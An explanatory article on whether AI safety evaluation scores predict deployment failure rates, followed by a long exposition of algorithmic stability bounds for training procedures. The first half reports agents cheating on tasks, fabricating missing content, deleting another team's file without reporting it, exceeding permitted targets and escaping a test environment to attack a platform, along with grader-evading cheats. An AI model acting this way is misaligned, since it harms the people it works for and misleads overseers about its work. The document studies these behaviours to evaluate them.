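# Algorithmic stability bounds and whether safety evaluation results hold after deployment

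## What does a safety evaluation score claim about deployment?

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something its developers or users don't want it to do, such as helping someone make a weapon, leaking private data or cheating on a task. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside firms run more afterwards. A test usually produces a failure rate, and people deciding whether to release or buy the model tend to treat that rate as a guide to what will happen once the model is in use.

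Whether a safety evaluation score holds after deployment is partly a mathematical question. Statistical learning theory studies when a result on a sample carries over to cases outside the sample. One of its standard tools is algorithmic stability. A training procedure is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes how the trained model performs on any input. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff showed in 2002 that a stable procedure produces models whose average error on the training data is close to their expected error on new data from the same source. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer proved that stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, is stable under certain conditions. The requirement that new data come from the same source matters for deployment because customers do not limit themselves to the inputs that testers chose.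 To judge whether stability bounds can help, we first need to specify what a safety score measures.

### How an evaluation produces a number

An evaluation needs inputs, a system to test and a grader. The inputs may be single questions, or long tasks that the model carries out in a mock office or code repository. The system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as instructions, tools and input or output filters. The grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether what the system did counts as a failure. The score is failures divided by attempts.

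A public example appeared in December 2026 in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models. One of its 17 benchmarks covers reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools) finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job. Each of the 20 models tested is scored by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the bottom of the table with 62.8%, and describes some of the set-up. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams' software depends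 on. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The percentages are shares of runs, not shares of scenarios as Faisal describes them. With 25 scenarios, every share of scenarios would be a multiple of 4%, and some of the percentages are not.

Averaging over scenarios also hides something that matters to a buyer. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. So would an agent that cheated in 0.8% of its runs on every scenario. A company whose work happened to resemble the one bad scenario would have a very different experience of the two agents, and the headline number could not have warned it. (Gray Swan does publish results by environment, so a careful reader can look.)

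The size of the test also limits the precision of the scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's score is just outside one end of that interval, and Gemini 4 Neon's is just outside the other. The test gives much stronger evidence of a difference between the top and bottom of the table than between neighbouring models.

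### Comparison, stress test or forecast

People put scores like these to different uses, and some uses ask much more of the test than others.

The least demanding use of a score is to compare models. Every model on the tracker faces the same items and grading rules, so a grader that is too harsh on everyone distorts the percentages more than the ranking. The scores can then support a statement such as "on this test, model A cheated less often than model B". That result alone is weak evidence of how the models would compare on other tests. On the tracker's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Faisal reports that the order changes and Google's newest Gemini models are among the strongest.

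In a stress test, testers instead pick hard inputs to learn whether a failure can happen at all and what it looks like. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, describes a test that the company built after its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives the model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

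The first figure does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its bounds in half of its customers' tasks, because the test tasks were unusual and the safeguards were off. Likewise, a failure rate of zero on contrived tasks does not predict a rate of zero in use, though this is easier to forget.

OpenAI presents the result as one test of the claim that customers "can delegate tasks with greater confidence" in the new model's judgment. The claim is fairly modest because it is only comparative. But it still assumes that an improvement on impossible tasks in a laboratory carries over to the tasks customers delegate, which the test cannot establish.

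The most demanding use of a safety evaluation score is to forecast how often a model will misbehave in deployment, such as the number of times per hundred thousand real conversations. The clearest disclaimer about this use comes from a developer, OpenAI. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) separates two goals that evaluations across the industry have mixed together. The first is to see how a model responds in situations that will hardly ever arise in use, and the second is to find out which kinds of misbehaviour will occur in use, and how often. OpenAI considers conventional test prompts well suited to the first goal but inherently biased for the second. Testers choose prompts with particular failures in mind, which may make the resulting rates "less informative about incidence" across the whole of deployment. OpenAI says it currently uses a set of such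 challenging prompts for system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) and for launch decisions.

OpenAI was recommending a new method when it wrote this, which is a reason to discount its argument somewhat. But whether or not the new method is good, a test deliberately filled with hard cases will give the wrong failure rate for a population in which hard cases are rare. The proposed replacement, deployment simulation, takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the candidate model write a new one, and counts the failures. A later section covers how accurate those forecasts were. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages, so stress tests are still needed for the rarest failures.

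OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divides its sections the same way. One section covers evaluations with challenging prompts, and another covers forecasts of misaligned behaviour from deployment simulation. The forecast covers internal traffic on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which is a narrower population than everyone who will use the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists alignment tests as one of several layers of protection, along with sandboxes, safeguards that block harmful output, and monitoring. For internal use by staff, it pairs testing with close monitoring of the model's behaviour, which suggests that OpenAI does not take test scores to settle how a model behaves in use. The company's longer-term aim is the safety case, a structured argument about risk in which a score would be one piece of evidence among others. OpenAI's *Towards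 safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the safety case "an aspirational north star".

Press coverage is looser. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers the finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat far less. Its headline presents such cheating as a sign of larger problems in "settings where the stakes are higher". Faisal, by contrast, warns that a low cheating score "is no safety certificate".

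### Is cheating a trait of the model?

The headline's inference has some merit. If a tendency to cheat is a fairly general trait of a model, then a test in one setting is evidence about other settings. Faisal quotes Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, who seems to have a similar idea in mind when he says that one wants to know "there is reasonable alignment in there by default". Faisal also cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

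But there is also evidence that the rate of cheating depends heavily on the situation. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs, one for each combination. With the same models and tasks, the average propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% under ordinary instructions to 8.5% under instructions that explicitly listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. However, four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

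Models may differ in a general disposition to cheat, so a ranking can be informative even though the rate of cheating varies by a factor of four with the wording of the instructions. This variation makes the rate hard to forecast. A customer whose instructions differ from the tester's should expect a different rate, and can't be sure whether it will be higher or lower.

### Risk and the three distributions

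Stating the problem precisely takes a few definitions. Let an item z be an input together with whatever determines which responses to it are acceptable. The loss ℓ(f, z) measures how badly model f does on z, from 0 up to some largest value M. For a yes-or-no safety failure the loss is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it does not, so M = 1. The *risk* of f on a distribution D is its expected loss when items come from D:

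R_D(f) = E[ℓ(f, z)], with z drawn from D.

For yes-or-no failures the risk is simply the failure rate.

The developer draws n training examples from the training distribution, D_train. The tester draws m items from the evaluation distribution, D_eval. Real uses of the model come from the deployment distribution, D_dep. These three distributions can differ, and they almost always do for a large general-purpose model.

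The average loss on the n training examples is the *empirical risk*. It tends to be lower than the risk on D_train, because training adjusts the model to do well on exactly those examples. The risk on D_train minus the empirical risk is the *generalisation gap*, which stability bounds limit. Testers avoid this bias by using a *held-out set*, which is data that nobody used to train the model or to select it from among other candidates. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not leak into training data.

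In these terms, a comparison of two models is a claim about their risks on D_eval. So is a stress test, except that the tester has made D_eval deliberately hard. Only the forecast is a claim about risk on D_dep.

Treating the scenarios as draws from a distribution D_eval is somewhat idealised, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the 25 scenarios rather than sampling them at random from a population of office and coding tasks. Repeating a scenario five times shows how much an agent varies within that scenario, but not how it would do on a new one.

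Risk on D_dep is also hard to observe directly. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents of agent misbehaviour that users reported in public posts, which nobody has verified. A classifier labelled 217 of them, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. That figure is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with the tracker's percentages. Calculating a failure rate would require the total number of runs, including those that went well and those whose failures went unnoticed or unreported.

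*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution a model was trained or tested on and the one it is used on. In one form, the inputs change but the right way to handle each input stays the same, as when customers ask for harder things than testers did. In the other, the correct answer to the same input changes. For example, the agent with the build cache might get identical requests at two companies. Deleting a large old file is a sensible way to free up space at a company that recreates its build files every night, but it breaks another team's work at a company that doesn't.

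To say how large a shift is, one common measure is *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A model failing on an item is an event, so the failure rates of one unchanged model on two distributions can differ by at most the TV between them.

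Finally, a *certificate* is an upper bound on risk that holds with stated confidence under stated assumptions. Suppose a tester draws 300 items independently from D_eval and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, this would happen less than 5% of the time. The tester can therefore certify with 95% confidence that the failure rate on D_eval is below 1%. This certificate depends on the draws being independent and applies only to D_eval.

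### Where the gap comes from

A reported score can differ from the failure rate in deployment for four reasons. Each accounts for the difference between one rate and the next in a sequence from the reported score to the deployment failure rate, so the four differences add up exactly to the gap.

| Part of the gap | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The failure rate counted on m test items | The rate that the same grader would report over endless items from D_eval |
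| Grader error | The rate that the grader would report on D_eval | The true failure rate on D_eval |
| Change of inputs | The tested system's true failure rate on D_eval | The tested system's true failure rate on D_dep |
| Change of environment or served model | The tested system's true failure rate on D_dep | The true failure rate on D_dep of the system that customers use |

Confidence intervals, such as the range from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, describe only the sampling error. Unlike the other parts, sampling error shrinks as the test grows.

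Grader error can be large. In the Kouremetis audit, the benchmark's own check passed 41.5% of attempts under ordinary instructions. The auditors reviewed the records and counted only 26.1% of attempts as honest solutions, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Because the benchmark measures skill, missing the cheating made the models look more capable than they were. A safety grader that missed cheating at a similar rate would make models look safer than they are.

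The change of inputs includes both forms of distribution shift. OpenAI points out that any release changes what people ask for, especially when users adapt to what the new model can do, so some shift is hard to avoid even with perfect records of past use.

The 48% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a different environment than customers had, because the tested system lacked production safeguards. Tools can also make the environments differ, since a web search or file system that changes from hour to hour is difficult to reproduce in a test. OpenAI found that such differences accounted for a large share of the error in its simulations. The division between inputs and environment is partly a matter of convention. Instructions that an operator fixes in advance count as part of the served system, but the same words typed by a user count as an input.

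The parts can also have opposite signs. Hard test items raise a score relative to the deployment rate, and a lenient grader lowers it. A score may be close to the deployment rate only because two errors offset each other, in which case fixing one of them makes the score less accurate.

### From 0.5% to 5% with the same model

In a hypothetical example, an agent does office work. Most of its tasks are routine, but some are blocked because a file is missing or the agent lacks a permission. The honest response to a blocked task is to stop and report the problem. The agent never cheats on routine tasks, but it cheats on a quarter of blocked tasks by making up the missing content.

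| Kind of task | Cheating rate | Tasks per 1,000 in the test | Failures in the test | Tasks per 1,000 in use | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0% | 980 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Blocked | 25% | 20 | 5 | 200 | 50 |
| All | | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |

The testers built a tidy mock office in which 2% of tasks are blocked. In deployment the share is 20%, because real offices are messier and people like to hand over tasks they got stuck on themselves. The failure rate rises tenfold, even though the model, its tools, the grader and the correct response to each task are unchanged.

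If tasks of each kind are otherwise alike in the two settings, the total variation distance is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. The failure rate changed by 4.5 percentage points, well within the limit of 18. Sampling error doesn't explain the change, because five failures in 1,000 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%, well below 5%. A test a hundred times larger with the same mix of tasks would only narrow the interval around 0.5%.

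The test can also rank agents incorrectly. Suppose a rival agent cheats on 1% of tasks of either kind. It scores 1% in the test, twice the first agent's rate, and 1% in use, a fifth of the first agent's rate. A stress test made up entirely of blocked tasks would have ranked the two correctly, but the first agent's score of 25% would have been five times its rate in use. Both tests measure the first agent accurately on the tasks they contain.

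The testers could do better by reporting the two kinds of task separately. A customer who knew that 20% of its own tasks were blocked could then multiply 25% by 0.20 to get the right answer, 5%. But the 25% would come from only 20 test items, so its 95% interval would run from about 9% to 49%, and the customer's forecast would range from 1.7% to 9.8%. This method would also work only if the testers had thought to distinguish blocked tasks from routine ones.

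## What does a uniform stability bound prove?

The office agent in the last example failed more often in use because its mix of tasks changed after testing. Stability bounds deal with an earlier and narrower problem, the generalisation gap between a model's empirical risk and its risk on D_train. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced the definition of uniform stability and the basic argument.

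### The definition

Write S for the training sample z₁, …, z_n, A(S) for the model that the training procedure A produces from it, and S−i for the sample without its i-th example. In Bousquet and Elisseeff's Definition 6, A has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S−i), z)| ≤ β for every sample S, every i and every input z.

This worst-case condition covers even samples that nobody will ever draw and inputs that D_train never produces. Most later papers define stability by replacing an example rather than removing one. Below, β bounds the change in loss from a removal and β_rep the change from a replacement. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so β_rep ≤ 2β.

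Stability is a property of the training procedure and doesn't measure how good the resulting model is. A procedure that ignored its data and always returned the same model would have β = 0, even if that model cheated on every task. The model's training loss would be a reliable estimate of its risk, but both would be high.

Most earlier theory measured how rich the set of possible models is. Stability depends instead on how the learning procedure searches that set, so it can give results even when the set is enormous. An old example is the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a majority vote of the k closest training examples. It can produce so rich a set of functions that the standard complexity measure gives no bound.

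Bousquet and Elisseeff also define weaker notions, which replace some of the worst cases with averages. *Hypothesis stability* limits the average change in loss over training samples and inputs from D_train. *Error stability* limits the change in the model's overall risk, so large changes on individual inputs can cancel out. More procedures satisfy these conditions, but the guarantees are weaker. For nearest neighbours with k = 5 and n = 10,000, hypothesis stability guarantees with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.15 above the leave-one-out error, which is the error rate when each example is tested on a model trained without it. At 99.9% confidence the margin is above 1, so the bound is vacuous. The margin grows like 1/√δ as the failure probability δ shrinks, whereas under uniform stability it grows much more slowly, like √ln(1/δ).

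### Swapping one example for a fresh one

The simplest result bounds the generalisation gap averaged over training samples, and its proof takes five lines. Let R be the risk on D_train and R_emp the empirical risk. Let z′ be a fresh example from D_train, and let S′ be the sample S with z_i replaced by z′.

1. E[R(A(S))] = E[ℓ(A(S), z′)], because z′ is a new draw from D_train that played no part in training.
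2. E[R_emp(A(S))] = E[ℓ(A(S), z_i)] for any i, because the examples all come from D_train independently and the procedure ignores their order.
3. E[ℓ(A(S), z_i)] = E[ℓ(A(S′), z′)], because z_i and z′ can trade names without changing any expectation. *This line needs z_i and z′ to come from the same distribution.*
4. Subtracting, E[R(A(S)) − R_emp(A(S))] = E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S′), z′)].
5. S and S′ differ in one example, so the right-hand side is at most β_rep, and hence at most 2β.

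The proof starts by comparing one model on two items, one that it trained on and one that it didn't. Stability doesn't directly limit that difference. Swapping the names of the two items turns the comparison into one between two models on the same item, and stability limits how much those can differ.

If the developer cared about the risk on D_dep, z′ would have to come from D_dep, and the exchange would fail. Suppose the training examples are all routine office tasks and z′ is a blocked one. The left side of line 3 is then the loss, on a routine task, of a model trained on routine tasks. The right side is the loss, on a blocked task, of a model that has trained on that same task, and the two losses need not be equal.

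### From the average to a single training run

A developer has only one training sample, so knowing the average gap over samples is of little use. The gap could be +0.3 on half of all samples and −0.3 on the other half and still average zero. Bousquet and Elisseeff rule this out with McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity F computed from n independent examples. If replacing one example never changes F by more than c, then F exceeds its mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2ε²/(nc²)).

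Here F is the gap, R − R_emp. Replacing one example changes R by at most 2β. It changes the average loss on the other n − 1 examples by at most 2β too. The replaced example is a different item altogether, so its loss can jump from 0 to M, but it carries a weight of only 1/n. That gives c = 4β + M/n. Putting this into the inequality, setting the probability equal to δ and adding the bound of 2β on the mean gives Theorem 12. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample,

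R ≤ R_emp + 2β + (4nβ + M)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Even with β = 0, this allowance includes M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which covers chance variation in which examples were drawn. For M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.012.

The bound is weak because of the factor 4nβ. If β = 1/n, the factor is 4 and the allowance shrinks like 1/√n. If β = 1/√n, the factor is 4√n, which cancels the √n in the denominator, so the allowance never falls below 4.9 at δ = 0.05, however much data the developer collects. That bound is vacuous for a loss that can't exceed 1. Yet the average gap in the same case is at most 2/√n, or 0.02 with 10,000 examples. Much of the later work is on closing this discrepancy.

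### Why a penalty makes training stable

Bousquet and Elisseeff's main examples of stable procedures use regularisation, which adds to the training loss a penalty on large models. The procedure picks the function g that minimises

(1/n)·Σ ℓ(g, z_i) + λ‖g‖²,

where ‖g‖ measures the size of g and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They assume that no function takes a value above κ‖g‖ at any input. They also assume that the loss is convex in the prediction and changes by at most σ times any change in the prediction. Theorem 22 then gives β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn).

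The theorem holds because the penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least 2λ in every direction. Removing one example takes away a term with weight 1/n and slope at most σκ, so the point that minimizes the objective moves by at most σκ/(2λn). This changes any prediction by at most κ times that distance, and the loss by at most σ times the change in the prediction. Multiplying the distance by κ and σ gives the theorem's bound.

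The bound doesn't hold without the penalty. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that a procedure that only minimises its training error can't be stable in their sense, and that a stable one must make a significant number of training errors. Neural networks also violate the convexity assumption, so those trained with stochastic gradient descent need a separate argument.

The soft-margin classifier, also known as a support vector machine, shows what the numbers look like. It computes a score f(x) whose sign is the predicted label, +1 or −1. Training minimises the average of max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the true label, plus λ‖f‖². For the share of new inputs that it labels wrongly, Bousquet and Elisseeff obtain

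R ≤ R_clip + κ²/(λn) + (1 + 2κ²/λ)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where R_clip is the average training loss with each example's loss capped at 1. With n = 10,000, κ = σ = M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the allowance on top of R_clip is about 0.037 at λ = 1 and 0.26 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.01 it is 2.5, which is useless.

The allowance of 0.037 requires a penalty of λ = 1, which keeps the training loss high. As ‖f‖ grows, the training loss falls with a slope of at most 1 and the penalty rises with a slope of 2λ‖f‖, so ‖f‖ is at most 0.5. Scores are then at most 0.5 in size, and even a correctly labelled example has a loss of at least 0.5. The guaranteed bound on the error rate therefore can't be lower than 0.537, which is worse than tossing a coin. At λ = 0.1 the scores can be large enough for the training loss to come close to zero, but the allowance is seven times larger, and reducing it to 0.037 would take about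 480,000 examples.

### Yes-or-no failures

Most safety metrics record whether the model failed, and uniform stability is poorly suited to such losses. Bousquet and Elisseeff explain why in Section 4.2.2. If the loss is always 0 or 1 and the procedure is deterministic, removing a training example either leaves the loss on an input unchanged or changes it by exactly 1. So β is either 0 or 1. If β is 0, no training example affects the loss on any input. Changing one example at a time can turn any training set into any other, so the procedure must return in effect the same model every time. If β is 1, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous.

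This applies to scores such as the share of runs in which an agent cheated. A training procedure could be stable in every ordinary sense, with each training example shifting the model's behaviour only slightly. But if one training example can change one borderline case from acceptable to unacceptable, then β = 1.

One remedy is a *margin loss*, which the soft-margin example used. It requires a model that produces a score and decides by the score's sign. The margin loss is 1 for a wrong decision, 0 for a correct decision whose score is at least a chosen margin γ from zero, and falls linearly from 1 to 0 in between. If removing an example changes any score by at most β, it changes the margin loss by at most β/γ, and Theorem 12 applies with that value. The margin loss is never smaller than the yes-or-no loss, so an upper bound on its risk also bounds the failure rate. The drawback is that narrowly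 correct decisions count as partial failures on the training data.

A filter that blocks requests above some threshold of estimated harm has a score of this kind. It's less clear what the score would be for an agent that deletes another team's file. The developer could invent one, but would then have to show that it changes little when a training example changes and that its sign matches the grader's verdict.

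The loss can also change by a small amount if a language model samples its words at random. The model may then fail on an item in some runs and succeed in others, so the loss can be defined as its probability of failure on that item. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general definition for randomised procedures, which averages the loss over the procedure's randomness before comparing the two training samples.

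Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, give a case where such stability is guaranteed. If the predictions satisfy ε-differential privacy, meaning that changing one training record multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, then β_rep ≤ e^ε − 1 for every loss between 0 and 1, including yes-or-no losses. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.01. The developer has to add enough randomness to meet the condition, which may make the model worse.

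The meaning of the average depends on where the randomness comes from. If it comes from sampling replies, the average is the failure rate of the model that customers use. If it comes from training, such as the order in which the procedure visits the data, the average is over all the models the developer might have trained. A bound on that average could hold even if the released model is worse than average.

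### Sharper bounds

Theorem 12 is vacuous when β_rep ≈ 1/√n. Feldman and Vondrak point out that the lowest expected risk in standard convex learning problems requires about this much stability. A stronger penalty would raise the training loss by more than it reduced the generalization gap, and a weaker one would let the gap grow.

Their 2018 paper improves the 2002 result in two ways. For losses between 0 and 1, they show that the average squared gap is at most 16β_rep² + 2/n, and that with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is below 8·√((2β_rep + 1/n)·ln(8/δ)). They prove the second result with a technique from differential privacy. They consider many independent training runs and select one with nearly the largest gap, using a selection method that is itself stable. Stability keeps the selected run's average gap small, so large gaps must be rare.

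Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, reduced the bound's stability term to order β_rep·ln(n)·ln(n/δ). Apart from logarithmic factors, this matches the bound on the average gap, so at β_rep ≈ 1/√n the training loss is almost as reliable as it would be for a model fixed before anyone saw the data.

*Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) replaced ln(n/δ) with ln(1/δ) and gave a much shorter proof. It also identified why the 2002 argument gives such a loose bound. The gap is an average of n terms that are only weakly correlated, so their errors largely cancel. The 2002 argument does not use this cancellation, and would give the same bound if the parts of the terms that depend on the rest of the sample were all copies of one variable.

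They asked whether the remaining factor of ln(n) could be removed. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removes it, proving a bound of order β_rep·ln(1/δ) + M·√(ln(1/δ)/n). Precisely, for every p ≥ 2, the p-th root of the average of |gap|^p is at most 33pβ_rep + M·√(2p/n).

These improvements concern how the bounds change as n grows. The table applies the bounds to the earlier soft-margin classifier, with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence. Each entry is the amount added to the training loss, and any entry above 1 is vacuous. Chebyshev's and Markov's inequalities convert the results about averages of powers of the gap into bounds that hold with 95% confidence.

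| Result | Stability term, up to a constant | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | β_rep·√(n·ln(1/δ)) | 0.037 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018, squared gap | β_rep/√δ | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.19 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018, high probability | √(M·β_rep·ln(1/δ)) | 0.31 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | β_rep·ln(n)·ln(1/δ) | 0.58 | 4.1 | 39 |
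| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | β_rep·ln(1/δ) | 0.093 | 0.34 | 2.8 |

(Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 theorem has an unspecified constant, so it gives no number.)

With this much data, the results with the best rates do worse than the bound from 2002, because their constants are large. The most useful bound is the one on the squared gap, which gives 0.19 at λ = 0.01, where every other bound in the table is vacuous. Its weakness is the factor 1/√δ, which grows large when a developer needs high confidence. Feldman and Vondrák mention that developers often need high confidence because they train many versions of a model and keep the one with the lowest training loss, so the bound has to hold for all the versions at once.

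The newer bounds improve on the 2002 bound when there is more data and the required confidence is higher. With 100 million examples, λ = 1/√n = 0.0001 and δ of one in a million, the 2002 bound gives 5.3, the squared-gap bound 0.42 and the 2026 bound 0.13.

### How much better could a bound be?

*A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) shows that the rate in n can't improve much. It constructs a stable procedure whose gap is at least β_rep/4 + M/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. The inputs point in so many different directions that a new one almost never resembles a training example. The procedure memorises the training data by shifting its prediction slightly towards each answer it has seen, which lowers the training loss by roughly three-eighths of β_rep but doesn't help on new inputs. The M/√n term comes from random variation in the training sample.

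The constants are less tight. For β_rep = 0.01, M = 1 and n = 10,000, Liu and Lu's procedure is guaranteed to have a gap of at least 0.003 with a probability of nearly 5%. The best upper bound in the table for the same stability is 0.19 at 95% confidence. The true worst case could be anywhere between the two.

Liu and Lu's result left open how large the gap can be in rare bad cases. Bousquet and colleagues had found random variables with the right behaviour, but their values were too large to come from a learning procedure with a bounded loss. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructed a learning procedure with this behaviour. For every p from 1 up to a fixed fraction of n, its gap is at least a constant times the smaller of M and β_rep·p + M·√(p/n), with probability at least e^(−p). The factor ln(1/δ) in the 2026 upper bound is therefore necessary. The procedure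 is highly artificial, and its number of input features typically grows exponentially in n, so ordinary training methods may well have smaller gaps.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, also prove matching upper and lower bounds and add two refinements relevant to safety metrics. The first replaces M in the main sampling term with the standard deviation of the model's loss on new examples, which makes the term much smaller when failures are rare. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no loss is about 0.03, so the term shrinks roughly thirtyfold. The stability term doesn't shrink, so to confirm a failure rate that low from training data, the developer would need β_rep to be well below one in a thousand.

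The second refinement concerns randomised training. Earlier bounds on the average gap over random seeds allow positive and negative gaps to cancel. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen instead bound the root mean square of the gap over seeds, with high probability over the training sample. They need stability only in a mean-square sense, not for each seed. Chebyshev's inequality then implies that at most one seed in 20 can have a gap larger than about 4.5 times the root mean square.

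The upper and lower bounds now agree up to constants, so a bound that uses only β_rep, M and n can't have a better rate. Dewasurendra observes that a sharper guarantee for a particular training method has to use further facts about it, such as the curvature of its loss or how its stability depends on the actual data.

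## Can the training of a large model be shown to be stable?

All of these bounds take β as given, so a developer must find β for a language model's training procedure before applying one. The penalty argument for support vector machines doesn't apply to neural networks, because their objectives aren't convex and training usually stops short of an exact minimum. A proof for neural networks therefore has to analyze the training steps.

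### Two runs that differ in one example

Stochastic gradient descent adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. At each step it picks a training example z at random and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. It then moves the weights w a little in the opposite direction:

w_new = w − α_t·∇ℓ(w, z),

where α_t is the size of step t.

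*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) bounds β_rep by comparing two training runs. The runs start from the same weights and use datasets that differ in one example. At each step, both runs use the example at the same randomly chosen position in their datasets. Let d be the distance between the two sets of weights.

The argument uses two constants. The Lipschitz constant L is the steepest slope of the loss, so moving the weights by a distance d changes the loss on any input by at most L·d. The same move changes the gradient by at most H·d, where H is the smoothness constant.

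At most steps both runs pick the same example, and the update multiplies the distance between them by at most some factor η. With probability 1/n they pick the position where the datasets differ. The two gradients may then point in opposite directions, but neither run moves by more than α_t·L, so this adds at most 2α_t·L to the distance. On average, then,

E[d_new] ≤ η·E[d] + 2α_t·L/n.

Multiplying the final distance by L gives a bound on β_rep. How useful the bound is depends on η.

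If the loss is convex in the weights and no step is larger than 2/H, a step on a shared example never pushes the two runs apart, so η = 1. The distance grows only through the rare steps where the examples differ. Theorem 3.8 adds these up:

β_rep ≤ (2L²/n)·Σα_t.

With a million examples, a million steps and a constant step size of 0.01, the step sizes sum to 10,000. The bound is then 0.02 if L = 1, but 2 if L = 10, which is vacuous for a loss that can't exceed 1. The bound also grows with training time, so ten passes through the data instead of one would raise it from 0.02 to 0.2 when L = 1.

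A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction. With a constant step size α of at most 1/H, each step on a shared example multiplies the distance between the runs by at most η = 1 − α·μ. Earlier differences therefore shrink as new ones are added, and Theorem 3.9 gives β_rep ≤ 2L²/(μn) however long training lasts. With a million examples, L = 1 and μ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0002. It has the same form as Bousquet and Elisseeff's result for regularised training, where the curvature comes from the penalty.

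### When the loss is not convex

For a neural network, the best available factor is η = 1 + α_t·H, so a small difference between the runs can compound. With a constant step size of 0.01, L = H = 1, and a million examples, the recursion's bound on the change in loss exceeds 1 after about 1,300 steps.

Theorem 3.12 avoids this in two ways. It requires step sizes that never increase and never exceed c/t for some constant c, so later steps are tiny. It also uses the fact that the two runs are identical until they reach the example that differs. The probability of reaching it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. The proof allows for the largest possible change in loss, 1, if that happens, and applies the recursion if it doesn't. This gives

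β_rep ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(H(n−1)))·(T/t₀)^(Hc),

where T is the number of steps. Choosing t₀ to make the right-hand side roughly as small as possible gives the theorem:

β_rep ≤ ((1 + 1/(Hc))/(n−1))·(2cL²)^(1/(Hc+1))·T^(Hc/(Hc+1)).

The table shows the result for a million examples and a million steps, with c = L = 1.

| Smoothness constant H | Best t₀ | Bound on β_rep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 0.003 |
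| 10 | 303,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 878,000 | 0.89 |

At H = 100, nearly all of the 0.89 comes from the term t₀/n. The bound is below 1 mainly because there is a 12% chance that training hasn't reached the changed example by step 878,000. What the network does after that step has very little effect on the bound.

These theorems average over the random order of the examples. Hardt and colleagues used them to bound only the average generalisation gap and left bounds for a single training run as an open problem.

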